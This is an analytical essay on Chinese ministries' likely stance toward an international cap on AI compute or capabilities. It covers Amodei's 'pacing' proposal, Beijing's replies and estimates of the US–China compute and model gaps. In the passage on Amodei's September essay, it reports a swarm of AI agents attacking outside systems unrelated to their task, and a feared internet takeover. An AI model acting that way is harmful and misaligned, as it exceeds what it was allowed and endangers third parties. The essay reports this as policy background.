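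At that day's Chinese government press conference, Wang also discussed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body that China founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Wang said it had 38 founding members and that China was working to get it running. The NDRC hopes to use it to align countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to produce practical results quickly. Wang encouraged each country to build AI systems that suit its own culture and needs. An organisation with that outlook could run training programmes or agree on standards fairly easily, but it would find it harder to enforce a single limit on AI for every country.

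#### A domestic law with room for companies

Much of what Wang announced in November concerned rules inside China, which still has no single national AI law. The NDRC promised to speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" law that would serve as the main framework for more specific ones. Safety standards and ethics rules would cover the whole life of an AI system. Wang told the government press conference that the legislation would also safeguard the supply of data, computing power and algorithms.

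The commission wants to ease the burden of these rules on companies. Firms would get transition periods before new duties take effect and guidance on how to comply. Regulatory sandboxes designed for each industry would let them test products under supervision without meeting every ordinary requirement. According to the news site ifeng's report on the Chinese government announcement, developers and operators would in return have to manage risks more carefully and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

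These domestic duties might help an international system later. A government can't warn other countries about an incident that a company has hidden from it, so compulsory disclosure at home would make Wang's international proposal more credible. The new five-year plan also mentions "trigger-based supervision", in which officials intervene once a set condition is met. This resembles the capability threshold, though the trigger need not be a model's ability and the response need not be a ban.

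### The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology

MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, usually presents international cooperation as a way to develop new industries. At the China Development Forum in Beijing on 22 March 2026, he said that fields such as quantum technology and embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines, should be a global "concerto" and not one country's "solo". *Future industries a 'concerto', not a 'solo', Chinese minister says* (Ma, 2026) also reports an offer to share Chinese innovations with the world. Li did not mention regulation in the reported part of the speech.

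At the World AI Conference on 17 July, the same day as the NDRC's plan, MIIT and several partners oversaw the release of an international action plan on AI ethics. They placed it within the UN's Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact, two agreements that already cover digital technology. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the plan calls for countries to act "in light of their national conditions" on the ethics of AI systems throughout their life, tiered control of risks, and governance that can change quickly.

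Tiered control means sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and putting stricter duties on the more dangerous ones. In principle, the top tier could consist of models that nobody may build, which would make it a capability threshold. The official summaries mention no such tier, and the phrase about national conditions would let each government decide how strict to be. According to the Chinese government, MIIT's next steps are milder: training for developing countries, open-source tools that explain models' decisions or correct their biases, and ethics lessons in schools.

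#### The Chengdu meeting

A week later Li chaired a meeting in Chengdu of digital and AI ministers from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), whose 21 members include China and the United States. APEC works by consensus, and its commitments are voluntary. The ministers adopted a Chengdu Statement on 23 July, and Li told reporters that all of them recognised the risks of AI. They had agreed to exchange experience on cybersecurity, data security, resilient supply chains and online fraud, according to 祝 (2026), *APEC数字和人工智能部长会议通过成都声明，加强安全治理协同*, a report for the business outlet Yicai.

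Li also said that the meeting had put further emphasis on building communications and computing infrastructure faster, according to the state news agency's Chinese report, 新华社's *APEC数字和人工智能部长会议通过成都声明* (2026). This call for more compute was the closest Li came in Chengdu to the subject of a compute cap. According to the same report, APEC ministers had endorsed open-source practices for the first time.

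Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, went further on safety, calling AI's risks a common challenge for the world and proposing that APEC members recognise one another's standards, monitor risks together and respond jointly to emergencies. The Chinese government's account of the meeting lists this proposal among China's plans for its work with APEC. Wang made very similar requests on 3 November, so by then officials of both ministries had backed shared warnings and emergency work.

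On 24 July Li addressed a related event and asked APEC's members to spread AI through industry, share its benefits through cheap and simple tools, keep supply chains stable, and agree on governance frameworks and standards with wide support (李 2026, *APEC数智赋能高级别对话在蓉开幕*). The request for stable supply chains is probably partly a complaint about American export controls, though Li did not name the United States. If so, MIIT does object to some international restrictions on AI, namely those that a foreign government imposes on China's suppliers. According to an English report, CCPIT's *China-APEC seek even tighter technology ties* (2026), Li offered joint "standards-setting, rulemaking and industrial development".

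#### Standards

MIIT does most of its practical work on AI rules through standards. On 26 August 2026, Xin Guobin, a vice-minister, told a State Council Information Office press conference that China had written nearly 200 key AI standards and that several cities were trying out ethics reviews (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). The standards are national and industry standards, so they apply inside China. The press conference was about industry and telecoms, and 闫's report doesn't mention international limits.

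On 24 November China's market regulator announced that the country was leading work on 78 international AI standards. The regulator coordinates with MIIT and other ministries on this work. According to 法治日报's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, 29 of the standards deal with general matters such as data governance, human-machine interaction and safety, and the other 49 concern particular uses, including smart cities and manufacturing.

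A technical standard is an agreed description of how a product should work or how to test it. It is usually voluntary until a law or contract requires it. Standards could help enforce a limit by giving inspectors agreed tests for a capability threshold or a common way to count operations. But governments, not standards committees, have to decide to forbid anything above a certain number.

Agreement on the tests would not be easy either. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under MIIT, has published an AI safety benchmark (a set of tests for comparing models). Wong and Fedasiuk point out that one of its categories covers politically sensitive content, such as territorial sovereignty and historical questions. Chinese and American officials could therefore both support "AI safety standards" while having quite different failures in mind.

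China also has a commercial reason to support international standards. Wong and Fedasiuk report that in 2025 it filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards bodies, many of them on AI and the internet. They argue that if other countries adopt rules like China's, Chinese models will already comply, while American companies will have to pay for special versions or stay out of those markets. They acknowledge disagreement about whether the number of proposals reflects real skill or an effort to inflate the count. Either way, MIIT can want international standards without being very worried about frontier AI.

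### What the ministries support and what they leave out

The three ministries' reported statements from August 2025 to November 2026 compare as follows.

| Subject | MOST | NDRC | MIIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and standards | Governance within the UN framework | Global governance rules and joint safety standards | Mutual recognition of standards and widely agreed frameworks |
| Developing countries | Capacity-building and open-source models | Affordable computing services and open-source models | Training in ethics governance and cheap AI tools |
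| Incidents | No reported position | Shared vulnerability notices, warnings and responses | Joint monitoring and emergency response |
| Compute | No reported position | More of it, with wider access | Faster construction |
| Compute cap or capability threshold | No reported position | No reported position | No reported position |

China could adopt every measure that the ministries support and still train larger models each year. Of these measures, incident warnings address the dangers of frontier AI most directly, but a warning usually follows a failure in a model that already exists. In the longer run, a shared record of serious incidents would give governments evidence about which capabilities cause harm, and they might use it to set a threshold for limits.

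The ministries' support for open source would be harder to reconcile with a threshold. All three present open models as China's contribution to the world, and the NDRC offers them to poorer countries as a way to catch up. A rule against releasing models above a certain capability would restrict this offer just as Chinese models became more useful. The ministries could accept an exception for the most dangerous systems, but they have not described one in public.

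The references to national conditions and national needs create a similar difficulty. They suit ethics reviews and school lessons, which can reasonably differ between countries, but a compute cap works only if countries count compute the same way and keep to the agreed figure. This language may therefore be the closest the ministries have come to objecting to caps, although it is common in Chinese diplomacy and MIIT did not direct it at them.

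### Whether the ministries object to a cap

None of these statements contains an argument against a compute cap or a capability threshold. A Chinese-language article or internal paper from one of the ministries may well contain one. Without such a text, anyone who attributes the objection to MIIT, the NDRC or MOST is inferring it from their programmes and the views of people close to them. Foreign ministry officials and Chinese scholars have openly rejected a slowdown, but they do not speak for the three ministries.

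The silence is weak evidence on its own because it has several ordinary explanations. The foreign ministry handles arms control. A host who wants 21 economies to sign a voluntary statement has good reason to avoid a subject that would divide them. The official accounts of the speeches are also short, and Chinese state media might leave out a passing remark about treaties.

Ministers also follow the leadership's wording closely, so it is hard to tell from their statements what a ministry itself thinks. In Chengdu, Li Lecheng began a press briefing with four points that Xi Jinping had made a week earlier, according to MIIT's newspaper, 中国电子报 (2026). One was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. Li's later remarks on safety may reflect that instruction more than a position MIIT reached on its own.

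The programmes are better evidence. The NDRC discussed AI computing power at its press conferences three months in a row in 2026. By the end of June, China's AI computing capacity was 2.8 times what it had been a year earlier, and the country had started using its first domestically made cluster of 100,000 AI chips. New investment in the national computing network should reach about 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, according to Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026).

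At that rate of growth, China would reach a national compute cap almost immediately. A cap set at the June 2025 level would have prohibited nearly two-thirds of the capacity China had a year later. A cap on single training runs would also restrict the new cluster. If its chips performed like those in the earlier 10,000-chip example, a training run using the whole cluster would reach a limit of 10^25 operations in about three days. As with the smaller cluster, the owners could still use it for other work, so this kind of cap would waste much less of the investment than a national cap would.

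The NDRC would therefore probably resist a national cap, as would MIIT, which wants computing infrastructure built faster. The evidence that they would resist a cap on single training runs or a capability threshold is much weaker. The evidence is weakest for MOST, because the ministry no longer plans high-technology industry and Chen's speech did not discuss compute.

The NDRC and MIIT drew up their investment plans when no treaty would have held American laboratories to the same limit. The plans therefore show what the ministries want to build while their main rival is free to keep building. The ministries might view a limit differently if the rival had to stop as well.

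## The argument that a cap would hold China behind the United States

A treaty that stopped American and Chinese laboratories at the same time would address China's worry that it might have to stop alone, but not its worry that whichever country was ahead would stay ahead.

Chinese officials and commentators came close to this argument several times in 2026, usually in a sentence or two and in answer to an American proposal. None of them set it out in full. Put in order, it has five premises:

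1. The United States has far more AI computing power than China.
2. Washington already restricts China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.
3. An international limit adopted now would fix both countries in roughly their present positions.
4. As the leading power, the United States would have the most say in writing the rule and in checking who obeys it.
5. The United States might break the rule, openly or in secret.

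If all five are true, China would be trading its chance of catching up for a promise it could not rely on, and it should refuse the cap.

### Facts and motives

The first two premises are factual and well supported. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, puts US AI compute at about nine times China's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article about the AI race, puts the ratio at about ten. The chip restrictions are on public record, though Washington has changed them several times.

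The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in compute. Abiri cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which compared the two countries' best models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The American lead shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. A Chinese planner could take this as a sign either that China is catching up and a freeze would come at the worst possible time, or that compute matters less than the first premise suggests.

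The third premise is a prediction that depends on the type of limit and on what would happen without one. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China's capacity kept growing 2.8-fold a year, as it did in the year to June 2026, while American capacity doubled each year, the ratio would fall from nine to about 6.4 after one year and 4.6 after two. A freeze today would prevent that gain. If American capacity also grew 2.8-fold a year, the ratio would stay at nine without a freeze, so a freeze would not worsen China's relative position.

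Parrack gives a reason why China's position could get worse without a limit. As AI improves, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so its advantage in chips increasingly lets it make progress faster. If that is right, Chinese officials who expect China to catch up by waiting may be mistaken.

The fourth premise is partly about motives. The United States would certainly have a strong bargaining position in any negotiation, but this would harm China only if Washington used it to write a lopsided rule. The fifth premise is mostly about motives, although how easily either side could cheat would depend on the quality of the inspections.

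The motive behind a cap does not determine whether it would hold China back, and even a cap proposed purely for safety could preserve an American lead. Chinese commentators in September 2026 wrote mainly about American motives, which were easier to attack than the effects of any particular cap.

### Amodei's September essay

The debate began on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier of AI. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve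 months.

Under "pacing", as Amodei used the word, companies would continue training models but take longer to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. An extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if used well.

The plan had three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law or other rules stood in the way. Last, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, considering whether anyone could verify compliance. Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order. Even so, China appears only in the third, and a Chinese reader could reasonably expect to be given rules that other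 countries had already written.

Amodei also said that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), his essay urged the American government to keep advanced chips and chip-making machines from China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. The essay also called for a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

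The two proposals fit together logically. A country that slows down while its rival does not will lose some of its lead, but it can slow down for longer and still stay ahead if the rival is short of chips. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down. But combining the proposals also put the first three premises of the Chinese argument into a single American document. Critics in Beijing already had evidence that Amodei wanted to keep the lead, because an Anthropic paper on AI leadership in 2028 had described the task for America and its allies as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage".

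The charge of inventing a danger to keep a lead has much less support than the charge of wanting to keep one. Amodei described specific incidents, including some at Anthropic, and committed the company to the first step whether or not others followed.

The essay was also not American policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with it, but President Trump said the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because it would give China the competitive edge. The US Treasury held the fifth premise with the countries reversed. A few days before the essay, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted its position that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

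Western critics disagreed about whom the plan would help. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that it would help China, the opposite of Beijing's view. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but found the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asked what it means to lead in AI, by how much and for how long, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. The Chinese argument also assumes, without demonstrating it, that a lead in AI would matter a great deal and would last.

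### Beijing's replies

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered on 14 September, telling reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. Guo asked all parties to promote open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

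Guo was milder on Tuesday, when a reporter asked about the American calls for a slowdown and how China assessed the risks of AI. Guo replied that the speed of AI's development made it more important to adjust regulation and to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He said China took AI's risks seriously, gave development and security equal weight, and had released a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework the day before. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also reports Guo's view that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own, and that the United Nations should be the main channel.

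Guo did not mention compute, chip controls or the American lead in either reply, as reported by Xinhua. Guo clearly disliked how the Americans had framed the subject, but did not say that China would refuse a limit binding both countries. In the second reply, Guo even accepted one of Amodei's reasons for concern, the possible loss of control.

According to Stan, who relays remarks from the *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, the commerce ministry was more direct and took the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". This would be the clearest official statement of the argument about motives, but the attribution rests on Stan's account. Two other *Global Times* articles from that week quote the foreign ministry's reply and do not mention the commerce ministry. In any case, the commerce ministry's anger does not show what MIIT, the NDRC or MOST thought.

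#### The experts in the *Global Times*

The experts in the newspaper came much closer to making the full argument. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, pointed out that Amodei admitted pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while also asking for restrictions on China's chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so slowing China down would also benefit its business.

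Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, gave the most careful version of the argument. He said AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing technological advantages or constraining other countries' development (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). This states the third premise as a condition that governance should meet. Xin did not reject governance, and he worried that a winner-takes-all contest would leave the major powers without basic coordination and safeguards.

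On 16 September other experts extended the charge to the American opponents of a slowdown. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports their view that both the companies asking for a slower pace and the officials refusing one wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, attributed the companies' position to ordinary competition, in which a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade thought talk of runaway AI was an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

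This version of the argument is hard to test, because support for a slowdown and opposition to one both count as evidence of the same plan. It is also hard to reconcile with the article's other evidence. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent, and a JPMorgan analysis that found China's new open models close to the American frontier. If China is that close with a fraction of the compute, American anxiety is easier to understand, but a cap on compute seems less likely to hold China back.

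Ma's prediction about AI companies was too strong. "No company will actually slow down," he said. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." By the end of November, both Amodei and Altman had disclosed that their companies had slowed some internal work. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Six weeks is a short time, however, and a company's voluntary delay is little evidence of whether the American government would keep a treaty.

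Some Chinese specialists shared the American concern. Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist and venture capital investor, argued for putting more resources into testing models' reliability and security "rather than expanding the boundaries of model capabilities", as quoted in Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*. He did not propose a treaty.

### The Hong Kong forum

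Amodei and Altman published new essays on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the international part of the plan as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Most of the essay concerned American law. He proposed five principles, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and called stopping or pausing AI altogether infeasible and undesirable.

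Two days later, on 2 December, several senior Chinese specialists responded at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, held at a university in Hong Kong. The *South China Morning Post* reported the discussion on 3 December. Faisal relays that report, and so does Kanchwala in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount." Gao thought regulators should work on making systems trustworthy rather than hold back AI over any single worry. Gao had described AI as a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers in a February 2025 *People's Daily* article, which Abiri quotes.

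Gao did allow an exception, under which restrictions could apply to systems able to exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This could amount to a capability threshold, depending on how regulators defined such systems, and it partly overlaps with Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement. Gao and Amodei disagree less about the systems that worry them most than about the general pace of AI.

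Gong Ke, executive director of the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, argued that evidence and market forces should decide how fast AI advances, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Gong compared AI with civil aviation, where innovation has continued under strict safety rules, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

The comparison with aviation supports more regulation than Gong's remark about market forces might suggest. An aircraft maker cannot put a new airliner into service until a regulator certifies it, and regulators can ground a whole fleet after a crash. If governments treated frontier models the same way, they would license them and could impose pauses. But aviation rules govern the safety of each aircraft and do not limit how many a country may build, so the analogy does not support a cap on national compute.

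Xue Lan, the dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, moderated the discussion and was more cautious. Xue warned that companies building leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it. If developers cannot predict that a system will exceed its design, Gao's exception, which applies only to such systems, may take effect too late, and regulators would need to act on some earlier sign.

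Neither Kanchwala nor Faisal reports that anyone on the panel said a slowdown would preserve the American lead. Gong's reference to vested interests comes closest. Gao said that development is valuable and that a general slowdown is the wrong remedy, an argument that would still apply if neither country were ahead.

The panellists also wanted to work with the United States. After Xi Jinping and Trump met in Washington in September, the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents. Gong suggested that they put the mechanism into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents a government must report. The mechanism's status is unclear, and the senior officials responsible for economic talks do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on it at the APEC summit in November.

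#### Ties to the Ministry of Science and Technology

Gao is a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. Neither account of the forum identifies the ministry the committee answers to or connects Gong's institute with MOST. A link to MOST is plausible, particularly for Gao, because the ministry has used expert committees on AI before. Without firmer evidence, the remarks show what prominent scientists with some access to government think. Even if Gao sat on a MOST committee, the role would be to advise the ministry rather than speak for it.

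### The wording of the 2023 Initiative

The complaints of 2026 used language that Chinese diplomats had adopted three years earlier. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was seeking technological hegemony, building exclusive clubs and maliciously obstructing other countries' technology. Abiri quotes the speech as an example of China's version of the arms-race story.

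Beijing put a more formal version of this argument into the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the same month Washington tightened its chip rules. In the text it later submitted to the United Nations, China states that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI regardless of their size, strength or social system. In the same paragraph, it opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI, and creating barriers through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

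The Chinese version is slightly sharper than the official English one. It refers to 发展壁垒, "development barriers", where the English has only "barriers". It also applies the word 恶意, "maliciously", to both the obstruction of other countries' AI and the disruption of supply chains. The English omits the word both times, so its readers would miss the accusation about motives.

This paragraph contains the second premise and much of the suspicion behind the fourth and fifth. It omits the third premise, that a shared limit would freeze the present order. In 2023 Beijing was objecting to what the United States was already doing without China's consent. Xin Qiang and others later raised the same objection to rules that China might be asked to join.

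One official from the three ministries, MOST's Wu Zhaohui, repeated part of the Initiative at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, saying that countries had equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size. Abiri reads this as an implicit warning against restrictive rules. That is possible, but Wu was repeating the government's text, not giving a separate MOST view.

### Has Beijing drawn a red line?

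Abiri goes further and argues, citing the 2023 Initiative, that China has signalled "a red line against enforceable ceilings". If this were right, the argument about an American lead would hardly matter, because Beijing would have ruled out every cap in advance.

The Initiative never mentions a ceiling on compute or capability, either to accept or to refuse one. The measures Beijing opposes there are "unilateral" or the work of "exclusive groups", and a treaty that China had helped to negotiate would be neither. Beijing also called for a testing system based on risk levels, asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. A government that wanted to rule out enforceable limits would have had little reason to support those talks, unless it expected them to produce nothing binding.

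Other passages give Abiri's reading some support. Beijing wanted decisions by consensus, a gradual approach and full respect for differences between countries' policies. Under a consensus rule, any government can block a ceiling, and respect for differences could justify exempting a government from one. The demand for equal rights and "equal rules" is more ambiguous. Taken literally, it would be met by an identical ceiling for every country, but not by a freeze that left the United States with nine times China's compute.

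China's later texts are similar. The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 affirms every country's right to independent development and encourages each to write AI laws suited to its own conditions, but it also advocates a global governance mechanism. Beijing's 2025 action plan calls for faster construction of computing infrastructure and lower technical barriers, but also for graded risk management and unified compute standards. Such standards could also help implement a cap, although Beijing wanted them to help countries build and connect more computing power. None of these documents accepts or rejects a binding ceiling.

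Abiri acknowledges that deliberations in Beijing are opaque and that scholars have to infer intentions from public messages and successive drafts of rules. These texts support the inference that China would resist a limit designed to contain it, but not the wider claim that it would refuse any enforceable ceiling.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a narrower claim that fits them better. It argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. This is also an American inference, but it is close to Xin Qiang's condition and leaves room for a deal on other terms. Beijing is less likely to welcome the method Salib and Goldstein propose. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring China to a mutual agreement, which in the Initiative's terms would be a unilateral coercive measure.

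## Which limits would preserve an American lead, and which would not

A freeze on each country's stock of AI chips would keep China in second place. The same ceiling on both countries' stocks would let China catch up if it could get enough chips to reach it, though American export controls make that very hard. A cap on the size of single training runs would restrict American laboratories first, so it would tend to narrow their lead even with export controls in place.

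### The lead in compute

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, according to the latest estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data on AI, estimates in its collection of findings *Geopolitics of AI* that about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

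Epoch AI's older estimates range widely. In May 2025 it found that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and five American cloud companies owned more than 70 per cent, a ratio closer to fourteen to one.

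Smuggling explains much of the difference between 5 and 10 per cent, because the 5 per cent ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.) Google's 5 million H100-equivalents made up about a quarter of the world total, which implies that the total was about 20 million and that China's 5 per cent was about 1 million. Adding the median figure for smuggled chips would raise China's share to around 8 per cent.

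Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally permit. Neither the ownership estimate nor the smuggling estimate includes these rented chips. The US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's cluster data and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because information about China's computing infrastructure is patchy.

It is unclear whether China is closing the gap. By the NDRC's count, China's AI computing capacity grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026, while the world's has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI instead measured the computing power of chips sold each quarter and found that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. On either figure, China's capacity is growing at roughly the same pace as the world's.

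### Chip production

The gap in production is wider than the gap in chips already installed. Epoch AI (2026) expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia should ship about 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with less than 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

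China's immediate problem in making AI chips is its shortage of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly enough to keep it working. China makes very little of it. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and has designed one of its 2026 chips around a slower kind that China can make in quantity. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

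Chinese memory production is growing, so by 2028 the weakness of the processors themselves should start to matter more. American controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, with 384 in one of its systems compared with 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack.

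### The lead in models

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from a few per cent in performance to most of a year in time. Stanford HAI relies on public votes on Arena. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, runs its own tests, some of them secret. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index.

| Measure | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | March 2026 | 39 points, or 2.7 per cent |
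| DeepSeek's own choice of tests | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI's index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The 39-point gap is more informative than the 2.7 per cent figure. Arena's scores resemble chess ratings, which have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing how any of them performed. In a chess rating system, a player with a 39-point lead has an expected share of wins of 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 per cent. Voters would therefore prefer the best American model's answer a little more often than the best Chinese model's.

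CAISI instead gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the model's chance of success depends on the difference between them. Each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds were roughly twelve times those of the Chinese model.

The measured gap between the American and Chinese models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On a public set of hard science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent and DeepSeek 90 per cent. On a largely private test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 79 and 46 per cent, and on CAISI's own unpublished programming test they were 78 and 44 per cent. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, or train on the questions by accident, and unpublished tests are much harder to prepare for. CAISI is part of the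 US government, which has an interest in the result, but it committed to its set of tests in advance, and its figure is close to Epoch's average.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows the same split. In July 2026 it tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). That ranking is based on people's votes on chat answers, which rarely involve hacking. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

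Research cited by Stanford HAI suggests that a high Arena rank may partly reflect adaptation to the website, since companies can try out several versions of a model and gather data from the voting. Stanford HAI's figure for the February 2025 gap also changed, from 1.7 per cent in its 2025 index to 0.4 per cent in its 2026 index. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 per cent in October and called it the lowest on record, so the newspaper was presumably using a different measure.

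The best single estimate of China's lag is probably seven or eight months, though it is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, a category that Chinese companies lead, have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. In late November, however, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the prospect of a gap of up to nine months and attributed it to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

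### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 2. The real ratio is probably somewhat higher.

A freeze at present levels would keep the ratio at 5 to 1 for as long as the treaty lasted. A treaty that let both countries grow by 10 per cent a year would also keep that ratio, but the absolute gap would widen from 8 units to about 12.9 after five years (8 × 1.1^5).

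A common ceiling has the opposite effect. If neither country may exceed 12 units, the United States can add only 2, while China can add 10. If China doubles its compute every year, it reaches the ceiling in about 2.6 years (2 × 2^t = 12, so t = log₂ 6).

The table compares the results after five years, assuming that the United States fills its allowance.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
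| Freeze at present levels | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 |
| Both grow by 10 per cent a year | 16.1 | 3.2 | 5 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 12, China free to grow | 12 | 12 | 1 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 12, export controls stop China at 4 | 12 | 4 | 3 to 1 |
| No treaty, both double every year | 320 | 64 | 5 to 1 |

Compared with the last row, a freeze leaves China no worse off in relative terms and prevents an absolute gap of 256 units. A Chinese official who expects China to grow faster than the United States still has good reason to refuse a freeze, but recent growth figures offer little support for that expectation.

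A proportional rule could also help China if it let China grow faster than the United States. If China could grow by 50 per cent a year and the United States by 10 per cent, they would be level in a little over five years. Washington would have to agree in writing to give up its lead on a known date, which would be hard for any leading power to accept.

### Keeping the export controls

The common ceiling helps China only if it can obtain the extra chips, which looks difficult. Stanford HAI counts about 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Applying Epoch's national shares to that total gives the United States about 12.3 million and China about 1.7 million. China would need more than 10 million more to match the United States, which is about twelve years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate.

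Twelve years is too pessimistic, because Huawei will expand and other Chinese companies make AI chips too. But the calculation casts some doubt on the assumption that China can double its compute every year by itself, because Huawei's whole output for 2026 would increase China's stock by only about half. If the official figure of 2.8-fold growth is based on a similar count, much of that growth must have come from imports, smuggling or other manufacturers.

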